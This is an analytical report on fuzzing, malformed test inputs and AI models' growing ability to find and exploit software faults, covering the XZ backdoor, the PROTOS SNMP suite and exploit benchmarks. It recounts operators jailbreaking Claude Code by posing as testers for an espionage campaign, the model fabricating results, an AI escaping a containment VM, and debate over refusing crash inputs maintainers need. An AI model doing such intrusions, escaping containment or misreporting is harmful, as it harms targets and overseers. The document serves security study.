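On 29 March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund disclosed a backdoor in the two latest releases of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. He found it while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer and had become a maintainer too. Jia Tan then added two binary files, one of them labelled as corrupt, to the folder of compression samples used for testing. A script that was in the release package but not in the public code repository extracted malicious code from these files while the software was being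 built and inserted it into the compression library. On some Linux systems, the remote-login service loads that library, so the holder of a particular secret key could have run commands on those machines. When Freund found the backdoor, the releases had reached mainly test versions and frequently updated versions of Linux.

The hiding place was well chosen because a compression library needs damaged archives for testing. Compressed data looks like noise, and a reviewer who found that a file would not unpack would have expected that from its name. The build script used the files as containers for malicious code, so they did their damage without any fault in a parser, unlike malformed inputs in the usual sense. One warning sign was that, as Freund pointed out, no test in the first of the two releases used the files.

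Reviewers can therefore learn little about a file's contents from a folder named "tests" or a request described as testing. They can check how somebody made the file and which test reads it. Go's developers revisited their samples in 2025 after a GitHub user, yosifkit, complained about difficulty checking how they were made. The user could reproduce the Go program byte for byte only by recreating the folder names on one Google developer's computer, and could not reproduce the C program at all. The developer replied that any program built with that version of Go would work for the test, and added the source files and fuller instructions. He expected the C program to remain difficult to reproduce because a matching copy requires exactly the right compiler.

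The defect in a malformed file is easier to make clear. A short script can write a valid image and then change one named field, with a comment on which rule the result breaks. The developer who asked for thirty damaged images might do better to ask the assistant for such a script instead.

### Faults behind a valid exchange

Many network protocols, unlike file formats, require a series of messages in a set order. A mail server requires the client to identify itself, name the sender and the recipient, and only then send the message. If a tester starts with a malformed message body, the server rejects it as out of order and never runs the code that reads message bodies, so the test has to complete the earlier steps correctly first.

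Random alteration is bad at this. Suppose a session needs three valid messages before the fourth, and a fuzzer's changes spoil each message nine times out of ten. The chance that a session gets as far as the fourth message is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one session in 1,000. If the fuzzer leaves the first three messages alone and changes only the fourth, every session gets there. The fuzzer then has to know which messages come first, and which values the server expects to see repeated later, such as a session number it has just issued.

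The rules for protocol messages are usually public. Internet protocols have specifications called RFCs, which describe the messages in ordinary English and often run to many pages. People used to translate them by hand into a grammar that a fuzzer could use, but language models can now do part of that translation.

ChatAFL, which Meng, Mirchev, Böhme and Roychoudhury presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, was an early system of this kind. It used GPT-3.5, now several generations old, in three ways. First, it prompted the model for a template of each message type that marked the fixed and variable parts, so that the fuzzer would alter only the variable ones. Second, it compared its seeds, which were recorded sessions, with the message types the protocol allows, and had the model add the missing types. Third, when fuzzing stopped reaching new code, it gave the model the messages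 exchanged with the server so far and prompted it for one likely to move the server into a new state.

ChatAFL exercised about 48 per cent more transitions between server states than AFLNet, an established protocol fuzzer that did not use a language model, but only about 6 per cent more code. This gap makes sense if much of a server's code handles messages the same way regardless of what came before. The additional transitions matter because some faults appear only when ordinary messages arrive in an unusual order. ChatAFL found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used servers, and AFLNet found three of them.

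Later work, such as SDLLMFuzz, has used the same approach for files, with seeds written by a model. Zou and colleagues explain that inputs that follow every rule are too similar to reveal many faults, but programs immediately reject inputs that break too many rules. The same problem applies to protocols.

Models can also get a protocol wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that models produce brittle or invented material, and a server may reject a message with an invented field at its first check, leaving the rest of its code untested. The risk is probably greater for the private protocols of industrial and medical equipment, because a model's training data may not include their specifications.

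The better a tester knows a protocol, the more their tests look like attacks. Random bytes sent to a mail server are obviously noise, but a test that sends a correct greeting, a correct login and then one message with a single wrong length looks like the work of a skilled intruder.

### The PROTOS test suite

The messages behind Snort's rule came from the University of Oulu in Finland. Their publication was an early, well-documented case in which people disputed whether to release a large set of malformed inputs to everyone.

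The Oulu University Secure Programming Group had been studying ways to find security bugs since 1996. In a project called PROTOS, it built test suites for whole protocols and used them to examine any vendor's products, whereas most testers focused on a single vendor. After finding flaws in several directory servers in 2001, the group turned to SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, which administrators use to monitor and configure routers, printers and other equipment.

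SNMP Research (2002), a company whose SNMP code many other vendors used, describes the suite as two programs that together send thousands of malformed packets. One program imitated requests to a device, and the other imitated traps, the alerts that devices send to a management system. CERT/CC's *Multiple vulnerabilities in SNMPv1 request handling* (2002) explains that one set of request tests broke the binary encoding, for example with false lengths, while a second set was encoded correctly but contained unexpected data, such as extremely long community names, which serve as weak passwords in SNMP.

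SNMP Research said that products from every vendor the group evaluated failed. Its own code had been in use for thirteen years without anyone running into these faults, and designers of SNMP software had not considered encodings this malformed. Some of the packets made small devices reboot.

The number of vendors affected is less certain than the headlines suggested. The Oulu group tested only about ten products and developers tested dozens more, and some products passed every test. Paller (2002), in the SANS alert *Widespread SNMP Vulnerability*, spoke of more than a hundred manufacturers and millions of routers and other systems. Otter (2002), in *Host of SNMP vulnerabilities threatens Internet*, reports CERT's more careful statement that more than 100 vendors were known to support the protocol and might be vulnerable.

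CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, passed most of the reports on to vendors. Its records show that it notified 3Com on 20 September 2001, almost five months before publication. It notified many other vendors on 9 or 10 January 2002, and Avaya on 24 January, 19 days before publication. Vendors received more than 130 reports, and the Oulu researchers write in The Simple Times that it was surprisingly common to get no answer. SNMP Research had shipped repaired software in 2001. It says that CERT/CC asked it not to alert customers on its own, to keep the flaws quiet until the joint announcement.

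The flaws did not stay entirely secret until CERT published its advisory on 12 February. On 7 February, in *new SNMP vuln?*, an engineer, Golomb (2002), asked a security mailing list about a Finnish tool that could reportedly disable a router with one packet. He had heard about it from three separate sources in 24 hours, one of whom said that several websites had taken the tool down to give vendors time. This was hearsay, but it fits Otter's report that CERT published the advisory because it was concerned that knowledge of the flaws was spreading quickly. The test suite was available for anyone to download, and Computerworld New Zealand reports that information had already begun to surface among attackers.

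The security company ISS objected that the suite could lead to "widespread use of new exploits". BankersOnline's *Tech Alert Briefing for 2/13/2002* (2002), summarising the ISS alert for banks, called PROTOS an attack tool "originally intended" to help with security assessments. It could crash SNMP software and hardware without any further work. The official record of the flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2002-0012* (2002), still cites the suite as demonstrating that attackers could exploit them.

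Another worry was what others would build from the suite. It contained no exploit, and SNMP Research announced on the day of publication that it knew of no way to gain control of a system with these packets. Ten days later, The Register's *Most SNMP vulns quietly lurking* (2002) reported that researchers working with SANS had taken about two hours to write a program that gained full control of several versions of Linux.

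The Oulu group argued for publishing its tests because such tests are slow to create and many developers would otherwise have none. Free suites gave everyone who wrote SNMP software a minimum set. Vendor statements collected by CERT/CC provide some support for this argument. ADTRAN, a maker of network equipment, was notified on 10 January, but said in its statement that it began running the tests in response to the public advisory a month later. CNT, which made storage equipment, ran the suite on its whole range and promised to repeat it as a regression test on every new release.

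CNT's statement also supports the critics. Three of the tests made one of its storage routers hang or abort until somebody restarted it, and the company did not expect to release a fix until April. For about two months, anyone could download test messages that would stop that router.

How much harm followed is hard to establish. By the morning of the announcement, CERT/CC (2002) had received reports of scanning and exploitation, which it was still trying to verify. More than a week later, The Register found that very little harm had occurred. But in the same article, Tina Bird of the security firm Counterpane warned that the absence of visible attacks meant little, because an attacker would work out which few test messages caused trouble and send only those. The early evidence fits both views. Publication clearly made some vendors test their products, but nobody could say how many attackers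 had used the suite.

### A file at home and a message to a live device

When a fuzzer crashes an image library on a developer's laptop, it saves the input file and restarts the library. An input can do a little more damage, such as filling the disk, but the effects usually stay on one machine whose owner agreed to the test.

A protocol message goes to whatever address its sender chooses, and the device there may serve thousands of people. The CERT advisory, republished in AusCERT's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Many Implementations of the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP)* (2002), lists routers, backup power supplies, medical imaging equipment and factory machinery among the devices that used SNMP. A tester could trigger many of the flaws without knowing the community name, which SNMP uses as a password, because they took effect before the device checked it. Some products failed even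 with SNMP switched off, so an administrator could have wrongly assumed that a test would not affect them.

Testing the live device is also often less informative. SNMP Research found that on most ordinary computers its code could read outside an array with no visible effect, so a tester who sent the triggering packet across a network would have recorded a pass. On a local copy built with a sanitizer, the same packet produces an error report that points to the faulty line. Developers who have the source code can also pass the bytes straight to the parser through a fuzz harness, without using a network.

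Many administrators have no source code and no spare device. Sickmon (2002), who managed an electrical company's network, asked the mailing list for a "friendly" way to check whether his printer was vulnerable, since his users would complain if it went down for even 30 seconds. For Hewlett-Packard's network printers, the advisory already listed the safe firmware versions, so an administrator could check the version number without sending any test messages.

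## The distance from a crashing input to a working attack

Suppose one of the thirty damaged images from the opening example crashes the image library. An attacker who wanted to use the crash to take over someone's computer would still have most of the work to do. He would need an input that reproduces the fault every time. He would have to find the cause, then work out whether the fault gives him any control over the program or only stops it. If it does give him control, he would have to build an exploit that works reliably on ordinary copies of the program, despite the defences around it. Finally, he would have to get the file to a victim who opens it in an unpatched copy.

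The developer's crashing image completes the first of these stages, and a sanitizer's report on it completes much of the second. She needs both to repair the fault. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that some security teams also build exploits to help them decide which repairs are urgent. But an ordinary test of a parser never needs a reliable exploit or a victim. Damaged images that the library correctly rejects don't complete even the first stage.

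A crash is a poor guide to whether a fault is exploitable. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old fault in the video library FFmpeg that lets a crafted video write a few bytes outside the memory set aside for it. Faults of this type often lead to exploits, but they expected this one to be hard to use. By contrast, the known input for a fault in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, crashed only a special build for developers and caused a harmless error message in the ordinary build. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 still turned that fault into a working exploit with several of V8's usual defences switched off, but it failed once they were back on.

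Two kinds of defence matter in most of the measurements below. Operating systems load the parts of a program at random addresses, so an attacker can't rely on anything being in a fixed place. Browsers also use sandboxes, which confine a web page's code so that a fault in one component doesn't give an attacker access to the rest of the machine.

### Inputs that do harm at once

Crashing a program that serves other people is already an attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, found a 27-year-old fault in the operating system OpenBSD. The fault let anyone remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the internet's basic connection protocol. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000. The maintainers' regression test for the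 fault would also crash unrepaired machines.

The same model found a fault in software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer. It couldn't build an exploit to take control of the computer, but Carlini and colleagues judged that a customer could easily use the fault to crash the computer. Archive bombs can also make a service unavailable without an exploit. Anthropic lists this kind of attack, called denial of service, among the uses that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model should always block.

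Web injection strings also skip the later stages. SQL injection exploits the way many websites build database commands by inserting text that a visitor has typed. If the site fails to keep the text separate from the command, suitable punctuation can make the database immediately run part of the text as a command. In cross-site scripting, the site puts the text into a web page, and other visitors' browsers run part of it as a program. In both attacks, the attacker doesn't have to work out where anything is in memory, and the vulnerable website passes his text to the database or browser that runs it.

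A test can reveal an SQL injection fault without attacking the site. A surname like O'Brien may be enough, because the site treats the apostrophe as the end of the text and reports an error. A string that reads other customers' records exploits the same fault and may be only a few words longer. A tester can therefore ask an assistant for strings that only cause an error or display a visible marker, and the test will be nearly as useful.

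### CyberGym

Until 2026, most tests of AI hacking ability stopped at the first stage and counted a crash as a success. One of them, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), still appears in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. It contains 1,507 faults in 188 open-source projects, taken from the records of OSS-Fuzz. Developers had repaired each fault at least three months before it was collected. The model gets the code from before the repair, typically about 390,000 lines, and a description of the fault, usually about 24 words long. It has to write an input that triggers the fault.

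To score the input, the benchmark runs it on two versions of the program, both built with a sanitizer. The input must crash the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. In one successful run, the agent read the code of an image reader, found a sample image in the project's files and used what it had learned to make a damaged image. Its first try did nothing, and its second crashed the program.

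In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the full set, at 17.9 per cent. GPT-5 reached 22 per cent on a sample of 300 faults when it reasoned at length, but only 7.7 per cent with minimal reasoning. Long inputs were especially difficult. Two of the leading models succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time when the known crashing input was over 100 bytes, as it was for two-thirds of the faults.

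Those results are out of date. In June 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders, scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, compared with 83.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. With scores this high, CyberGym no longer separates the best models very well, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses other benchmarks. The closest to CyberGym is SEC-bench Pro, in which a model must find faults in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox and write inputs that demonstrate them. GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4 per cent, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 79.1 per cent.

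CyberGym's scoring rule also describes a good regression test, which should fail before the repair and pass after it. A maintainer who asks an assistant for a test to go with a repair wants the same file that would earn a point on CyberGym. In a system card, that file counts as evidence that the model could help attackers. The benchmark has also helped defenders, since Wang and colleagues' agents exposed 18 incomplete repairs and 34 previously unknown faults, some of them in a separate search of current software. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer benchmark with 920 faults in 139 projects, is closer to a developer's whole job because the agent must find a fault, trigger it and write the repair.

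### How fast the gap has narrowed

Anthropic's experiments with Firefox tested finding faults and exploiting them separately. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found faults in the browser, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, all of which described real bugs. Anthropic then had the model try to exploit the faults it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000 according to the website Anti-Abuse. ThreatCluster's *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* reports that five other Claude models failed on a fault that Opus 4.6 had exploited. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. These attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, so they would not have been enough to take over a whole browser.

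Anthropic also runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and grades the worst crash from each on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 produced up to 175 crashes on the lowest step and about 100 on the second, but only one on the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the two lowest steps and took complete control of the program's execution in ten cases. It therefore improved on Opus 4.6 much more at exploiting faults than at causing crashes. But it still took complete control in fewer than 2 per cent of its crashes.

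Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured where models get stuck between a crash and an exploit. They gave nine models 41 patched bugs in V8, with the patch for each but no crashing input, and left V8's defences on. The table shows how many bugs some of the models took to each stage, counting the best of three attempts.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the fault | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained control beyond the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
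|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

Most models publicly available in May 2026 could trigger many of the faults, but almost none got past the sandbox. GPT-5.5 did complete one exploit when it ran in OpenAI's own coding agent. Some of the faults in V8's compilers seldom crash the engine because they make it produce wrong code instead. Mythos Preview built exploits from three of these faults, so finding a crash isn't always necessary for building an exploit.

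Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far apart on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. That may be true of benchmarks that only require a crash.

ExploitGym starts one stage later. It gives the model a crashing input and tests whether it can write an exploit. Its 898 faults come from OSS-Fuzz projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. With a two-hour limit and standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, GPT-5.5 120 and Opus 4.6 15. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 45, or 5 per cent of all 898, and GPT-5.5 exploited 21.

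GPT-6 Astra narrowed the gap again in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4 per cent on a slightly smaller version of ExploitGym, compared with 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22 per cent for Claude Opus 5. These runs had no two-hour limit, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from May. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that some of these old faults may have been in its training data. In one case, the model failed to exploit the fault it was given and exploited a different one from memory instead.

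To check for memorization, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 faults that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent. Memorization probably explains part of the perfect score, but Astra still did much better than the older model.

Results on current software are less consistent. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser to attack, with up to 64 helper agents and no hints. It took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some defences, and another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One success was an exploit for a browser's JavaScript engine,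 but the browser's sandbox was off, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it. The two companies tested Astra on different targets, and it may also have had more time and helpers in OpenAI's tests.

Few measurements cover an attack from start to finish. In Irregular's simulations of long, multi-step attacks, Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol 27 per cent. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a version of Mythos completed every attack simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. It revised that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised rate.

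### Is help with crashes safe?

A crash is not an exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows only that a fault is real and reachable, not that an attacker could use it to do harm. But an AI company can't conclude from this that helping people cause crashes is safe. For denial of service and web injection, little or nothing remains to be done once someone has the input. For other faults, whether helping is safe depends on whether the person asking can get the missing stages somewhere else.

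ExploitGym comes close to testing this directly, because its agents start from a crashing input that someone else made. In May 2026, GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, turned only 4 of the 898 inputs into exploits, so a crashing input was almost useless to someone with only that model. With GPT-6 Astra and no safeguards, that person would have turned about two in five into exploits.

Some of those starting inputs were regression tests. Google keeps the crashing files from its V8 fuzzers private, so for those faults Wang and colleagues took the inputs from the tests that V8's developers had published with each fix. A project that publishes a test with its fix also gives attackers the first stage, which they can use against anyone who hasn't yet updated.

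However, an attacker who has a model that can build exploits needs little help causing the crash. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 ExploitBench faults without being given a crashing input. On ExploitGym, it broke into 69 more targets through a different fault from the one it was given. If an assistant refuses to write a crashing input for a known fault, such an attacker loses a little time, while a maintainer may lose a regression test. Weaker models can often write the input as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration that Fable 5 had written for one fault.

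Helping to generate crashing inputs for faults that are already public still seems reasonably safe, mainly because these inputs add so little to what an attacker can already get, and no longer because exploits are hard to build.

That reasoning doesn't cover faults that nobody else knows about. If a strong model finds a new fault in widely used software and writes an input that triggers it, it has supplied something a weaker model might never have found. The user could then take the input to another model for the exploit. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers this possibility because it includes users who combine individually permissible steps from different accounts and products. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding faults that other widely available models can't find. It also tries to stop the model from generating exploits automatically, because attackers can sometimes work from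 a public report or a patch. The limit on finding faults also affects developers who want to find them in their own software before an attacker does.

It is uncertain how long the missing stages will stay hard to get. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. OpenAI released Astra to the public less than four months later, but with safeguards that make it refuse to write exploits. An open-weight model at that level would have no such safeguards. An attacker could give it a published regression test and ask for the missing stages, and users would have much less time to install the repair.

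## What defenders and attackers have gained so far

Defenders' gains are much easier to measure than attackers', because maintainers and AI companies publish counts of the bugs they fix, while attackers try to leave no record. In 2026, AI models found bugs far faster than people could check and fix them.

### Faults found and faults repaired

By May 2025, after more than eight years, Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz had helped fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*.

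Several AI programmes published totals in 2026. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, but gave no total for repairs. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks the company's own search of open-source projects. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) covers the use of the same model on Firefox. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives figures for Codex Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. The security company Trail of Bits keeps the tally for Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI pays researchers to find and repair bugs with open-source maintainers.

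| Programme | Found or reported | Confirmed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source search, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates, 5,087 reports sent | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms checked | 629 |
| Mozilla, bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| Codex Security, March to June 2026 | No total given | No total given | Over 70,000 marked by people, over 500,000 judged automatically |
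| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | No separate total | 466 |

Mozilla has had the clearest success. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of the 271 bugs in the table, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

Mozilla had tried using older models, such as GPT-4, to read risky code, but they raised too many false alarms. The new system runs on Mozilla's existing fuzzing infrastructure. The model has to write and run a test case for each suspected bug, so engineers never see the ones that don't reproduce. The model's ability to write crash-triggering inputs is therefore a large part of why its reports were usable. Mozilla generally judges how serious a bug is by the symptoms that AddressSanitizer reports rather than by building an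 exploit, and it assumes that an attacker could exploit any serious memory fault with enough effort.

Anthropic's totals need to be read with more caution. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reports after finding that many duplicated one another.

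Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's severity ratings with those of maintainers. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the figures come from Anthropic's own records. The security writer Bruce Schneier also found the data suspicious, objecting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic has since begun to publish details of individual findings after the period for private repair ends.

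Maintainers have repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic reported. In May the figure for serious flaws alone was 75 of 530, or 14 per cent, so the share doesn't seem to have improved much in the five months since, although new reports kept arriving. At Patch the Planet, where researchers help to write the repairs, 23 per cent of all reports, including those that maintainers rejected, have been fixed. Repairs for another 213 are waiting for approval.

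Codex Security's half a million repairs far exceed these numbers, but software judged whether the problems had been repaired, and OpenAI doesn't say how many findings were real. Codex Security's customers also mostly repair their own code. Anthropic gives this as a main reason companies using one of its tools patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while volunteers were taking much longer.

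### The burden on maintainers

In 2025, the complaint was that AI-written security reports were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, estimated that the share of security reports describing a real flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to LWN. He thought people were sending AI-written reports for the money, since curl paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. The project ended its rewards on 1 February 2026.

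By April, the junk reports had largely stopped. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes better reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate. A month later, he was getting more than one long, detailed and usually credible report a day, and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). Good reports are in one way harder on a small team than bad ones, because the team can't dismiss them.

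Other projects have had both problems at once. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at one time. Many of the people sending them can't answer a maintainer's questions about the flaw. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Writing on a security mailing list in July, Stanley (2026) wanted people to take over routine maintenance, rather than more reports or consultants, so that the experienced members would have time to evaluate vulnerabilities.

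A bug report is much quicker to check when it includes an input that triggers the crash. Anthropic's 112 Firefox reports each came with a minimal test case. Of these reports, 22 concerned security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). SC Media reports that Mozilla said the test cases allowed its team to "quickly verify and reproduce each issue". So an assistant that helps find a bug but refuses to write the input that triggers it leaves the maintainer with more work.

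Filtering findings before contacting maintainers also helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### Repairs that nobody has installed

A patch protects only the people who install it. None of the totals in the table measures installations, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be in wide use. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but a library inside a medical device or an old web server may go unpatched for years.

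In the meantime, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and computers without the patch remain exposed. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world through such computers, even though Microsoft had released a patch for most supported versions of Windows eight weeks earlier.

Researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. High and critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, which leaves users a month or more to install the patch before the details appear. Mozilla normally keeps its bug reports private for several months after a repair. These periods date from when few people had the expertise to turn a patch into an exploit, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do some of that work.

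OpenAI's handling of flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, shows how much work it takes to release a fix carefully. One team found a critical flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and another. The response took two months. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI has since proposed for such cases. Maintainers and researchers would first write the fix and use AI models to look for ways around it. Distributors, hosting companies and makers of web filters would then get early notice so they could prepare, followed by governments and a wider group of operators, before the patch became public.

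Telling more people about the flaw makes a leak more likely, and taking longer to prepare gives attackers more time to find it themselves. Zorz notes that time may run short if widely available AI tools are close behind the models that find the flaws. Two teams found the same PHP flaw, which suggests that a third could have found it too.

### What threat reports document

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of attackers they have caught using their models. The best known of these attackers is a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes the group's attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

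The group's operators connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools and told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. The model then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attack. The model sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results, much as maintainers do.

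Other reports from 2025 describe more familiar crimes. In August, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In October, OpenAI reported on scams, propaganda and help with malware, and concluded that attackers mostly used AI to speed up what they already did. Google described experimental malware that contacts a language model while it runs, to rewrite its own code or get commands. Microsoft emphasised phishing in its annual *Digital Defense Report* and said recipients clicked on AI-written messages far more often than on ordinary ones.

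None of these cases, as the companies describe them, involved AI-made fuzzing inputs. The closest is GTG-1002, in which the model probed live systems and wrote code to exploit what it found. But all of the cases are more than a year old, and models have since become far better at exploiting faults. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer used to contain AI agents. The firm reports that the model escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* warns that fleets of agents could exploit weaknesses before people can repair them. These sources show what an attacker could do with such a model, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it.

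Threat reports would also probably miss most fuzzing. An AI company sees only its own customers, so it learns nothing about an attacker who runs an open-weight model independently. Even on the company's own service, a request for a fuzz harness or a folder of damaged images looks like a developer's work, so investigators have little reason to look closer. The victim doesn't see the fuzzing either, because the attacker can do all of it on a private copy of the software. Investigators who later find the exploit usually can't tell how the attacker found the flaw. The absence of fuzzing from these reports is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't use AI for it.

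### Why each new bug costs more

There is so little evidence about attackers that theory has to fill some of the gap. One useful result concerns what either side gains from buying more computers.

For *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Falk ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. But each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed, because a fuzzer first finds the bugs that many inputs trigger, and the remaining bugs are triggered by fewer and fewer inputs.

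Suppose a program has one bug that takes an average of one machine-hour to find, a second that takes two, a third that takes four, and so on. Count a bug as found once the fuzzer has run for that bug's average time. One machine running for a day provides 24 machine-hours and finds the first five bugs, which take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The sixth takes 32 machine-hours, so finding it within a day requires two machines. The seventh takes 64 and requires three.

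| Machines running for one day | Machine-hours | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 5 |
| 2 | 48 | 6 |
| 4 | 96 | 7 |
| 32 | 768 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 24,576 | 15 |

Increasing computing power a thousandfold only triples the number of bugs found. However, 32 machines take half an hour to find the same five bugs that one machine finds in 16 hours.

This helps a project that has already fuzzed its code for years. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer mostly rediscovers bugs that the project has fixed, and needs much more fuzzing to find a new one. It helps less if the program has very many rare bugs, because the attacker needs only one of them, and the two sides may find different ones by chance.

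The result assumes that the fuzzer, its harness and its seeds stay the same, and that running many machines together adds no overhead. It also requires some bugs to be much rarer than others. The exact doubling in the example is a simplification.

AI models undermine the first assumption because they improve the harness and the seeds. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a better starting corpus triggered more bugs in the same time with no extra machines. The research team FuzzingBrain has reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them after auditing harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running. Repairing one broken harness exposed a fault that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. The broken harness couldn't reach that fault, so running it on more machines would not have helped.

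An assistant that writes harnesses and seeds therefore provides what is hardest to replace with computing power, and does so for whoever is asking.

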